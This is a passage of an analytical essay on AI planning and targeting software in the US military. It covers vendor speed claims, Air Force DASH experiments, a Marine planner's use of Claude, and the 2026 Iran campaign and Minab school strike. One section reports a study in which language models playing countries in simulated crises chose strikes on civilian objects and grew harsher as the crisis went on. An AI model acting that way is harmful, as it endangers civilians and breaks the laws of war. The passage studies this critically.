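One use is planning what Markoff calls a pulse. Aircraft may be able to open a gap in a strong enemy's air defenses only briefly. Planes, sensors and supplies have to come together from distant bases, hit their targets within about ten seconds of the planned time, and leave before the gap closes. Markoff says planning a pulse now takes three or four days and needs to take minutes or seconds. If one aircraft's sensor fails on the way, the software should find a replacement without delaying all the others.

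Smack divides planning into three time frames, and at first it developed each with a different service.

| Time frame | Question | First developed with |
|---|---|---|
| One to six months ahead | Which targets to attack over the campaign, and in what order | Marine Corps, for one to three months |
| One to four days ahead | What to do next within that plan | Air Force |
| The present moment | How to respond to a change | Navy |

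Only the first of these is long-range planning as a joint headquarters would understand it. Taken literally, the time frames also leave a gap between four days and one month, where much of the headquarters' "future operations" work falls. Smack is now combining the three, so that a decision made in seconds would still fit the plan for the following month. That could be more useful than three separate tools.

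The quality of the plans depends heavily on the experts. Markoff says simulating the physics in full detail would take too much computing power, so the company fills the gaps with human knowledge. That knowledge becomes outdated, and he includes his own, since he left the Marines in 2017. Thousands of variations on a battle also tend to share the same basic idea of how the enemy fights. If an expert removes something because they think it would never happen, the program may never learn to deal with it. Israeli officers made that kind of judgment when they dismissed Hamas's attack plan as beyond its abilities.

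### The argument for looking further ahead

The people who make and use these tools argue that the best strike today may be a poor choice for the campaign, which was Markoff's worry in Mosul. Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026), which announced new funding in August, makes the argument more generally. It contends that a campaign depends on whether a scattered force can keep working toward its objective while communications fail, resources run out and the enemy adapts, a problem that a drone able to find its own target does not solve.

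Supply and basing strengthen the case for longer-range planning because they take a long time to change. A commander who discovers in week three that a base has too little fuel cannot fix the problem in an hour, however quickly the staff can approve a strike. Hammond and colleagues value long-range plans for this reason, as commands can use them to decide which troops and equipment to have ready. Much of this work is arithmetic. If a force has 500 interceptors and uses 40 a day, it will run out on the thirteenth day, and software that shows the staff such shortages early could be very useful even without information about the enemy's intentions.

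Other arguments do require forecasts. In Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025), Admiral Sam Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said AI could help detect whether China was using a large exercise as cover for an attack. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further, describing a hypothetical AI agent that would work in a planning cell and understand geopolitical trends and national policies. Paparo's proposal would be easier to test, but real attacks are rare, so it could take many years to learn how much to trust the warnings.

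Forecasting the enemy is also the part of planning where a mistake does the most damage. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design for automated planning and warns that a wrong prediction of the enemy's actions can lead to the wrong strategic decision. It recommends using AI to improve these predictions, but acknowledges that few evaluations of complete systems are public.

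### When to save missiles for later

A made-up example shows how good a forecast has to be. A force has 100 missiles and could hit 100 targets today, each worth 1 point to the campaign. With probability p, another 60 targets worth 3 points each will appear in week three. Assume that every missile hits, no more missiles arrive in time, and today's targets will be out of reach by week three.

Firing everything today scores 100. If the force fires 40 missiles and holds 60, it scores 40 today and another 180 if the later targets appear. Its expected score is therefore 40 + 180p, and holding is better only if

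40 + 180p > 100, which means p > 1/3.

Holding the missiles back scores 130 on average if the later targets have a 50% chance of appearing. If the chance is 20%, holding them scores only 76, and the force would do better to use them immediately.

A planning tool can help by predicting whether the valuable targets will appear. Suppose they appear in 30 out of 100 such campaigns. Without a prediction, the commander should fire everything, since holding 60 missiles would average only 94. Suppose the tool is equally accurate whether or not the targets appear. After a warning, the commander should hold the 60 missiles only if more than a third of the tool's warnings come true.

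| How often the tool is right | Share of its warnings that come true | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 100 |
| 55% | 34% | 101 |
| 70% | 50% | 113 |
| 100% | 100% | 136 |

A tool that is right 70 percent of the time brings a substantial gain, equal to 13 missiles' worth of today's targets, while one that is right 55 percent of the time adds about one. A commander who held missiles back after every warning from a tool no better than a coin toss would average 97 and would do better without the tool.

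The answer also depends on the targets. If today's targets are depots that will still be there in week three, the force loses little by waiting, because it can hit them later if nothing better turns up. Missile launchers, however, may fire in the meantime. If each of the 60 launchers the force spares does half a point of damage, waiting makes sense only if p exceeds one half.

Two of the numbers are particularly hard to supply. Someone has to decide that a later target is worth three times as much as one today, and that judgment depends on the war's aims. The other number, p, depends partly on the enemy, who may notice that the force is saving its missiles and keep the valuable targets hidden until week four.

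### What the makers promise

The makers mostly advertise how quickly their software helps write a plan, a measure the missile example does not include. In March 2026 Smack Technologies promised planning "in seconds" for all three of its time frames. By August it was promising campaign plans in minutes and updates in seconds. Grant Demaree, Onebrief's chief executive and a former Army officer, said in Axios' *Grant Demaree wants to make military staff "superhuman"* that staffs using the software worked a bit over three times as fast, and that they could work more than 100 times as fast in the coming years.

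Independent supporters often make the same kind of argument. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends smaller, AI-enabled staffs largely because they could make decisions in minutes instead of days. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli 2025), a study of AI planning by an Italian Army major, credits AI with a faster tempo, more courses of action and less work for the staff.

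These are real benefits, and faster planning can make a forecast more useful. If new intelligence in week two makes the valuable targets unlikely to appear, a staff that can replan in an hour may still find a good use for the missiles it saved, but a staff that needs a month will be too late. Acting on an uncertain forecast is also less risky when the plan is easy to change. But none of this shows that a tool's forecasts for week three are any good.

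### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that calls for both kinds of software. *AI Joe* (Knight, 2026) quotes the strategy's promise of an "AI-first" force that would use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That phrase gives neither kind priority when money or skilled staff are short.

The strategy set up several projects for others to follow. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes one of them, Ender's Foundry, as a way to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it more closely to software development and operations. Thunderforge and Omega depend on simulations, so better ones could improve the plans they produce. Other projects are more obviously about speed. Open Arsenal, for example, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years".

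The strategy also relies on commercial AI companies, and planning staffs already use their models. Onebrief says it built its assistant on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Knight reports that soon after the strategy appeared, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's limits on using its models in autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A dispute about weapons could therefore also disrupt planning software.

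Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a short policy paper, praises the strategy for putting speed first but says the Pentagon still lacks "credible proof" of which tools improve planning. It calls for every major war game that uses AI to compare staffs with and without the tools, measuring the quality of their courses of action and how well they identify risks, as well as their speed. Scale AI sells such tools and would presumably have cited strong comparative results if it had them.

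## 2024 to 2026: tests of AI planning tools

By October 2026, Scale AI was advertising a 36 percent gain in speed from Thunderforge. The US Air Force and the Army's staff college had compared people working with and without AI tools, and a planner at US Forces Japan had described using language models on a real campaign plan. Together these accounts make a good case that AI can speed up parts of planning, but there is very little evidence on whether it helps staffs anticipate what will happen weeks later.

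### Thunderforge's 36 percent

The Thunderforge result appears in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of a Breaking Defense item. An unnamed "leading defense research organization" reportedly ran independent tests in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster and did work as good as or better than that of control groups. Mission analysis is the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require, what forces it has and what it still needs to find out.

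The same item promotes an eBook by Scale AI, and no report by the testers is public. Outsiders therefore have only the vendor's account and cannot tell how many teams took part, what problem the teams worked on or who judged the quality.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the web page that offers the eBook, broadens the claim and advertises a 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time." The original figure covers only mission analysis, the second of seven steps in joint planning. If mission analysis took a quarter of the total time, doing it in 36 percent less time would shorten the whole process by 9 percent. Still, the original figure is more believable than many in this field, because it is modest and the testers apparently used control groups.

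The figure also does not cover the draft plans and automated war games that Thunderforge is meant to produce. Scale AI says the simulations will give commanders "probability-weighted analysis". Those probabilities would be forecasts that someone could check for accuracy, but not by measuring how long a staff spends on mission analysis.

Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. That would be a much better test of a plan than timing its first steps, but the published result does not cover how any plan fared against an opponent.

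### Two students against a staff of 14

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a small comparison at the US Army Command and General Staff College. A staff of 14 students did mission analysis in the usual way, with very little help from AI. Two other students built a set of AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and used them to prepare the same briefing. One agent read the orders and Army doctrine, then listed tasks, constraints and risks. Another analyzed the enemy and the terrain. A third combined their work into a mission statement and a timeline, and a fourth made the slides.

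The larger staff took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. In total, that is about 70 hours of work for the larger staff and 4 for the pair. Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. They thought the agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students did. But the agents left out risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in the instructions.

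The labor saving is so large that a more careful experiment would probably still find one. The quality score is harder to interpret because it measures how closely the AI briefing resembled the human one. Even an excellent mission statement could not score above 100 percent, and if both teams misunderstood the enemy in the same way, the shared mistake would count as agreement. Weist and Kepley do not say who did the scoring and report only one trial. Their agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so a newer model might do better.

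### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more numbers from its tests than anyone else. Its experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, last about two weeks and take place in Las Vegas. Software companies work beside air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each team writes a small program to help with one kind of decision, and the battle managers try it in a simulated battle.

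Henley (2025) describes the first round in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. They had to decide what actions were possible and permissible, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying something on the map. With the software, they decided seven times faster on average. Because they used their existing tools first, practice may explain some of that improvement.

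The second round required choosing a weapon for a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than anyone could read. The third round required a fuller course of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. Henley reports the results of that round in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

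| Round | People alone | Software | Usable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Comparison run without the new tools | Decisions seven times faster and three times as many valid solutions | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's, with one tool at about 70 percent valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Less than a minute | 97 percent for the best tool, 48 percent for people |

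Estimates of how much faster the software was in the second round range from 16 to 400 times. The times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force and imply that it was 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per option, which makes the software 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said it was only 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. None of these accounts reconciles the numbers. The 400-fold figure is the least useful, because a commander who needs one good option gains little from the tenth.

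### Why more of the plans worked in September

In September 2025 the general told reporters that the options the software generated in the second round "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, in which the software had picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He thought two weeks was too short for developers to build in the necessary checks.

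The Air Force had reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be right, because battle managers make mistakes too. Ohlund also said that fixing one algorithm would have raised a company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

The 97 percent score in the third round does not establish that the software had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds. The task was different from before, and 97 percent was the best tool's score, with no published scores for the others. Henley reports that weather was not fully part of the simulation. Organizers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

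Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the briefing material in a form its program could use. The human planners received the same 20 or so pages but had to remember them while solving unfamiliar problems and being deliberately put under stress. Most knew air operations best, but some problems involved ships or electronic warfare, and one planner had only two years of training. An experienced joint staff would probably score well above the planners' 48 percent.

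The comparison still has some value, because wars produce unfamiliar problems and tired staffs, and a program that retains every page of a briefing has an advantage in those conditions. But Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could carry out.

Checking the options also takes time. Suppose a tool offers ten options in 8 seconds and 70 percent are usable, so about three contain a mistake. If an officer needs two minutes to check each one, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the people in the second round needed to write three. If the software ranks its options well, the officer might check only the top two and finish in just over four minutes. That would be about four times faster than the old method, which is still useful but far less than 120 times.

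At 97 percent, there is still about a 26 percent chance that at least one of ten options is flawed if mistakes occur independently, even though checking feels less necessary. The flaws are likely to be subtle, like the one involving the infrared sensor, and an officer in a hurry could easily miss them.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three kinds of software into one sequence. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends resembled the previous results. Neither article reports what share of the plans were usable.

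Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a further round that summer, gives no performance figures. In it, Ohlund said the experiments were moving on to ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to what campaign planners do, but the results will be harder to score, because experts may disagree about which risk to accept even when they can agree that a sensor does not work through cloud.

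### Campaign planning at US Forces Japan

Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, used language models on that kind of problem. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how planners there used the models to summarize, draft and reorganize material for a real campaign plan. They worked mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which they accessed through the Maven Smart System.

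The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. The models repeatedly produced neat descriptions of its roles, missions and functions. Every description was easy to defend, but each ranked one role above another, and each failed at a different point.

Each new version of the scheme took almost no effort to produce, so the planners could generate several and study where each one failed. They eventually decided that no single scheme fitted the command, and advised the commander to accept three distinct roles, each with its own missions and functions.

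Denzel wants staffs to work this way more often, showing commanders several ways to frame a problem and the point at which each one fails. He worries that staffs will instead use a model to quickly write a balanced plan that seems to address every objective, and may then never decide what to give up. He says he has seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the same danger, but they expect training and human review to limit it.

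Unlike the DASH results, this evidence comes from real planning work over a sustained period, and Denzel has no planning product to sell. But it is one participant's account, and there was no second team doing the same work unaided for comparison. Experienced planners might have reached the three roles through ordinary argument. The account also does not show whether the resulting plan was good, which may take years to find out.

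### Can data settle priorities?

Denzel also argues more broadly that "priority is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority." If so, a better model or more information would not remove the need for a commander to choose.

In a made-up case where this is right, a staff scores each of three plans out of ten for its effect on military readiness and on relations with an ally.

| Plan | Readiness | Alliance |
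|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The scores alone eliminate plan C, because B is better in both respects. Choosing between A and B requires a weight, w, for readiness, which leaves 1 − w for the alliance. Plan B scores 5 whatever the weight. Plan A is better only if

8w + 2(1 − w) > 5, which means w > 1/2.

Better intelligence could correct the scores of eight and five, but someone still has to choose w, the weight given to readiness relative to the alliance.

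The best reply to Denzel is that many military priorities are about means, and data is much more useful for settling those. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that decides where to place up to 16 platoons among 14 locations before an enemy battalion advances. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements. The program simulates 256 of them, varies the better ones and discards the worst as it goes. With ten platoons, it needs to evaluate only about 4,500 arrangements.

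The program finds priorities in the sense that it can show which crossroads deserve the most troops. But people first set it to favor arrangements in which the enemy loses a lot of combat strength and their own side loses little. It also covers only one battle, leaves out terrain and weather, and assumes that the enemy keeps to the same routes however the fighting goes.

Data can also make a disagreement about aims matter less. If further study raises plan A's alliance score from 2 to 4, plan A becomes better for any w above 1/4, so two officers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on the plan. Some apparent disagreements about aims are about facts. A commander might put the alliance first in the belief that the ally would otherwise close its ports, and evidence could show that this is wrong.

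Some of the DASH-2 tools already ranked options by the commander's stated intent. Software might even estimate w from a commander's earlier decisions, but peacetime choices may be a poor guide to what the same commander would sacrifice in a war.

Denzel is therefore right about the final weighting of aims but draws the limit too broadly. His own example also fits slightly awkwardly with his argument that campaigns need "deliberate imbalance", because the planners in Japan recommended leaving the three roles unranked. He answers that the commander could then set priorities within each role. The recommendation may well have been wise, but it postpones the hardest choice until two roles need the same troops or money.

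### Language models in simulated crises

In another group of tests, language models make the decisions themselves. The Pentagon was testing such models in simulated conflicts by July 2023, and a colonel involved said the military could deploy them "in the very near term".

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations set in three regions, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models represented countries in conflict and chose actions over a series of turns. Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and measured how much civilian harm they would accept.

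All three models chose some illegal targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models' choices became more harmful to civilians as the crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. A test with a single question would have missed this increase.

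These are serious errors, but all three models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The study compares the models only with one another, so it cannot show whether human players would have become harsher in the same situations.

Most staff planning is quite different from this test. In the staff college experiment, agents wrote an analysis for people to read and correct, and the agents could not order a strike. In a real headquarters, the usual legal checks should also come before any attack, though they only help if people do them properly.

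The resemblance is much closer in automated war games, where models may play one or both sides. If a model playing the enemy tends to grow more violent with every turn, the simulation will overstate how fast a real enemy would escalate. A staff might then prepare for the wrong war, even though no model chose a real target. Developers could apply Drinkall's method here by running the same crisis with several models to see whether forecasts of the enemy depend on the model used.

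### Few tests look weeks ahead

The published comparisons mostly cover a few minutes or hours of work. The DASH evaluators judged whether forces could carry out an option, which is necessary but gives little information about how the enemy would respond. Denzel's planners worked on a campaign, but he reports no forecasts that later events confirmed or contradicted. None of these tests shows that a tool helped a staff foresee something weeks in advance.

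Intelligence officials are also cautious about how much AI can contribute to forecasting. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, who said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". This is one official's opinion, not a test result, but forecasting an enemy's next moves depends heavily on that kind of analysis.

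The forecasts would not be especially hard to test. A staff could ask the tool for the probability that a rival's carrier will leave port within three weeks, record the answer, and wait to see what happens. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the carrier sails and 0.49 if it stays. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so a tool must average below 0.25 over many questions to add anything.

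In the earlier example of saving missiles for later targets, a tool that was right 70 percent of the time was very useful, while one that was right 55 percent of the time was nearly worthless. Testers would need only about 65 unrelated yes-or-no forecasts to have roughly a four-in-five chance of telling the two apart, at the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm. A large headquarters could collect that many in a few months from questions about ship movements, exercises, repairs and deliveries.

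Wartime forecasts would be harder to judge. If a tool warns that an enemy will attack a port and the commander reinforces it, the enemy may go elsewhere, and a good warning will look like a false alarm. Large war games against live opponents could help, because organizers can repeat the same situation and act on the warning in only some of the runs. Experienced planners should also forecast the same events without the tool. If they are right 70 percent of the time, a program that only matches them may save work but does not help the commander predict further ahead.

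## February to April 2026: how fast the United States struck Iran, and the errors

Operation Epic Fury was the first large air campaign in which the US military relied on the Maven Smart System. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day and more than 13,000 before the ceasefire of April 7. Also on the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Supporters of faster targeting cite the number of targets struck, while critics fear that the school was hit because checks failed to keep up. It is hard to establish how much the software contributed to either the pace of the strikes or the attack on the school.

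### Targets, strikes, weapons and flights

One target may require several weapons, and one aircraft can hit several targets in a single flight, but reporters often treat targets, strikes and weapons as the same thing.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 900 in 12 hours | Strikes | An unnamed US official |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets | US Central Command (CENTCOM) |
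| More than 2,000 in 96 hours | Weapons, on 2,000 targets | The Pentagon's AI chief |
| 13,000 in about a month | Combat flights | CENTCOM |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets, which some reports call strikes | CENTCOM and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

Sources disagree about whose strikes the figure of 900 covers. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) attributes them to the United States and Israel together, while TWZ, a defense news site, attributes them to the United States alone. Israel said it had struck 500 targets. If the 900 strikes include Israel's, the American share may have been about 400, or 33 an hour. If they were all American, the rate was 75 an hour. Either rate could fit CENTCOM's first-day count, reported by Defense One (2026), of more than 1,000 targets struck by the United States. The lower rate would mean that the Americans sped up after the first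 12 hours, and the higher rate that they had already carried out most of the day's strikes by then.

Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, gave the clearest figure for weapons. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports his sworn statement that US forces, with the help of AI, had fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That is about one munition per target, which suggests that CENTCOM counts small objects separately. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* explains that launchers, radars and bunkers can each count as a target, so a single base could contain many targets.

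CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 "targets struck" in the campaign by April 6. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also spoke of targets, but the summary of Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026) describes the same total as strikes. CENTCOM had not disclosed how many munitions it used, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports that a week before the ceasefire, CENTCOM had counted 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights, so the totals for targets and flights are easy to confuse.

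*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, by Kane and Chaudhry (2026), repeats Project Maven's claim to have accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) shows that hitting that many took more than a week, so the figure cannot be a daily count of strikes in Iran. It more likely describes how many targets the system can process.

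### The pace after the first day

The United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, far more than its daily average afterward. The 72-hour total of 1,700 reported by Phillips (2026) in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* implies about 350 on each of the next two days. The average rose to about 470 a day over the following week. It then settled at a little over 300, judging by the roughly 6,000 targets in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and the 11,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026).

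"A thousand targets a day" fairly describes the start of the war, but not the war as a whole. The average across all 38 days was about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total. The pace rose again on the night of the ceasefire, when US forces struck 800 targets, according to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the campaign opened at more than double the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They do not say which days they compared or whether they counted targets, strikes or flights. The choice of days matters because the 2003 war began with an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein, and ground troops crossed the border before the main air attack. American aircraft in 2003 also had to support those troops, and fewer of their bombs were guided. A doubling is plausible, but it reflects these differences as well as 23 years of improvements in software.

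### Targets chosen before the war

The best reason not to credit the first day to faster targeting is Caine's own description of the campaign as "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", reported in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran* outlines that planning. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. Specialists match weapons to the targets, and lawyers advise the commander. Planners turn the results into a war plan, which the operations staff divide into daily air tasking orders. Since detailed work on a day's sorties normally starts about 72 hours ahead, staff must have chosen most of the first day's targets before the war. Many of these were headquarters, missile sites and other fixed sites.

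The first day therefore mainly shows what a force can do with a prepared target list, as did Israel's opening attack on Iran in June 2025. AI may have helped prepare the list, because Maven can propose targets before a war as well as during one. That would be a real benefit, but it would help the same staff produce more targets rather than respond faster to targets that had just appeared.

The later weeks are a better test. The rise to 470 targets a day shows that the staff did not run out of targets after the opening, as Israel's air force once had in Gaza. But the staff may have been working through the prewar database, and the destruction of Iran's air defenses may have let more aircraft fly. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets its staff found after February 28, or how long it took to strike each one. The times for mobile missile launchers would be the strongest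 evidence in favor of speed.

### What AI did, according to Cooper and Palantir

Admiral Brad Cooper gave few details to support his claim that AI did days of work in seconds. He mentioned only "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Other senior officials were more specific. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

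Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made the largest claim. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he predicts that people will remember Iran as the first large combat operation that AI drove and made "substantially more productive". He also points out that targeting is mostly a bureaucratic process, which fits what the XVIII Airborne Corps found in its exercises. Sankar has an interest in the success of his company's system, and neither he nor Cooper compared the staff's work with what the same staff did without it.

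Craig Jones of Newcastle University, who studies military lawyers, has no such product to sell. In Angelo (2026), *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, he argued that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He spoke three days into the war, before much was known about the planning. If the United States managed even a third of this war's opening pace in 2003, with far less capable software, a staff with months to prepare might have come much closer to it without AI than he suggests.

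Accounts also differ on what the language models did. Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. Forecast International, based on reporting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes a smaller role. It says Claude coordinates other parts of Maven and makes them easier to use, but does not search satellite images for objects or recommend targets directly. Without Claude, by this account, operators would have to do more steps by hand.

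The two descriptions may overlap. If an officer asked Claude for the missile sites near a port in order of importance, Claude could query other programs and present their results as a ranked list. Whether Claude "generated" those targets would then depend partly on how the word is defined. Forecast International admits that its picture of Maven is somewhat speculative, but its narrower account is easier to believe. The XVIII Airborne Corps achieved its best-known results before the Pentagon began working with Anthropic in 2024, so language models cannot account for most of what Maven does.

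### The Minab school strike

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school as the children were starting their school week. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had a website and was active on social media, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

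Reports of the death toll range from 156 to about 180. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead. Kane and Chaudhry give the same total and say 120 were children. In March, Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) cites Iran's ambassador to the UN for at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180 in May. The mission had the most time to check its count, so "at least 156" is the safest figure, though the true number may be higher.

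The first findings came from the US military's own inquiry, which reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11. The target data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which still listed the building as part of the base. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the main finding with its own sources and reported that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause.

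Later reporting suggests that someone in the US government had correctly identified the site as a school. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarizes an investigation that found the military had missed a note saying so. The Decoder also describes flaws in the DIA's target database and delays in moving to a new one.

In September, the UN mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, rejecting the idea that the missile was meant for the base next door and went astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding of "reasonable grounds" to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's conclusion is compatible with the military's preliminary account, because a crew can hit the building it was told to hit even if the people who chose it were wrong about what it was. But under the mission's finding, old data does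 not excuse the strike.

The Pentagon was slow to explain what had happened. Cooper told Congress on May 19 that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Lawmakers later said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM had held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Associated Press (2026) found in early July that the Pentagon had still not given a final public account, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the missile hit the school.

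### Old data, human error or software?

Old data is the best-supported explanation. The record of the building was about ten years out of date, and no later check caught the error before the strike.

The outdated record survived because of human error. Analysts failed to update it, and the staff who reviewed the target failed to notice a wall and a working school. Former officials and other sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, took this view within three weeks of the strike. American forces have made such mistakes without any language model. Lawfare cites the August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and argues that the Pentagon's process is at fault, not the mere presence of AI.

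It is less clear whether software contributed to the error. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude mistook the school for a military building. The mistake was already in the database, so a program using that data could repeat it without making a new one. Maven may have made the old record look more trustworthy by placing it on the same map as fresh images. It may also have moved the target along so fast that nobody looked at it again. Forecast International favors the second explanation, arguing that CENTCOM could not keep up with checking the DIA's data against newer imagery at that pace.

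The timing counts against that explanation. If the school was on the list that planners had refined for months, they had plenty of time to compare it with a recent photograph, so inattention seems a more likely cause than lack of time. Speed could still have mattered indirectly, because a staff preparing thousands of targets has less time for each one, even over several months.

Minab is therefore an awkward example for both cases. It shows that months of preparation offer little protection if nobody rechecks the plan's assumptions, and software that helped staff prepare a longer target list would have made that rechecking harder. It is not evidence that a strike within minutes of a detection is more likely to go wrong.

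### Ten wrong targets in a thousand

A force that strikes twice as many targets with the same care can expect to hit twice as many wrong ones. If 1 percent of targets were wrong, a list of 1,000 would contain ten mistakes on average, and a campaign against 13,000 would include 130. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all of the first 1,000 right would be about 1 in 23,000.

The rate may not stay constant. Suppose 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch four out of five of those.

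| Proposed targets | Wrong proposals | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60% | 40 |

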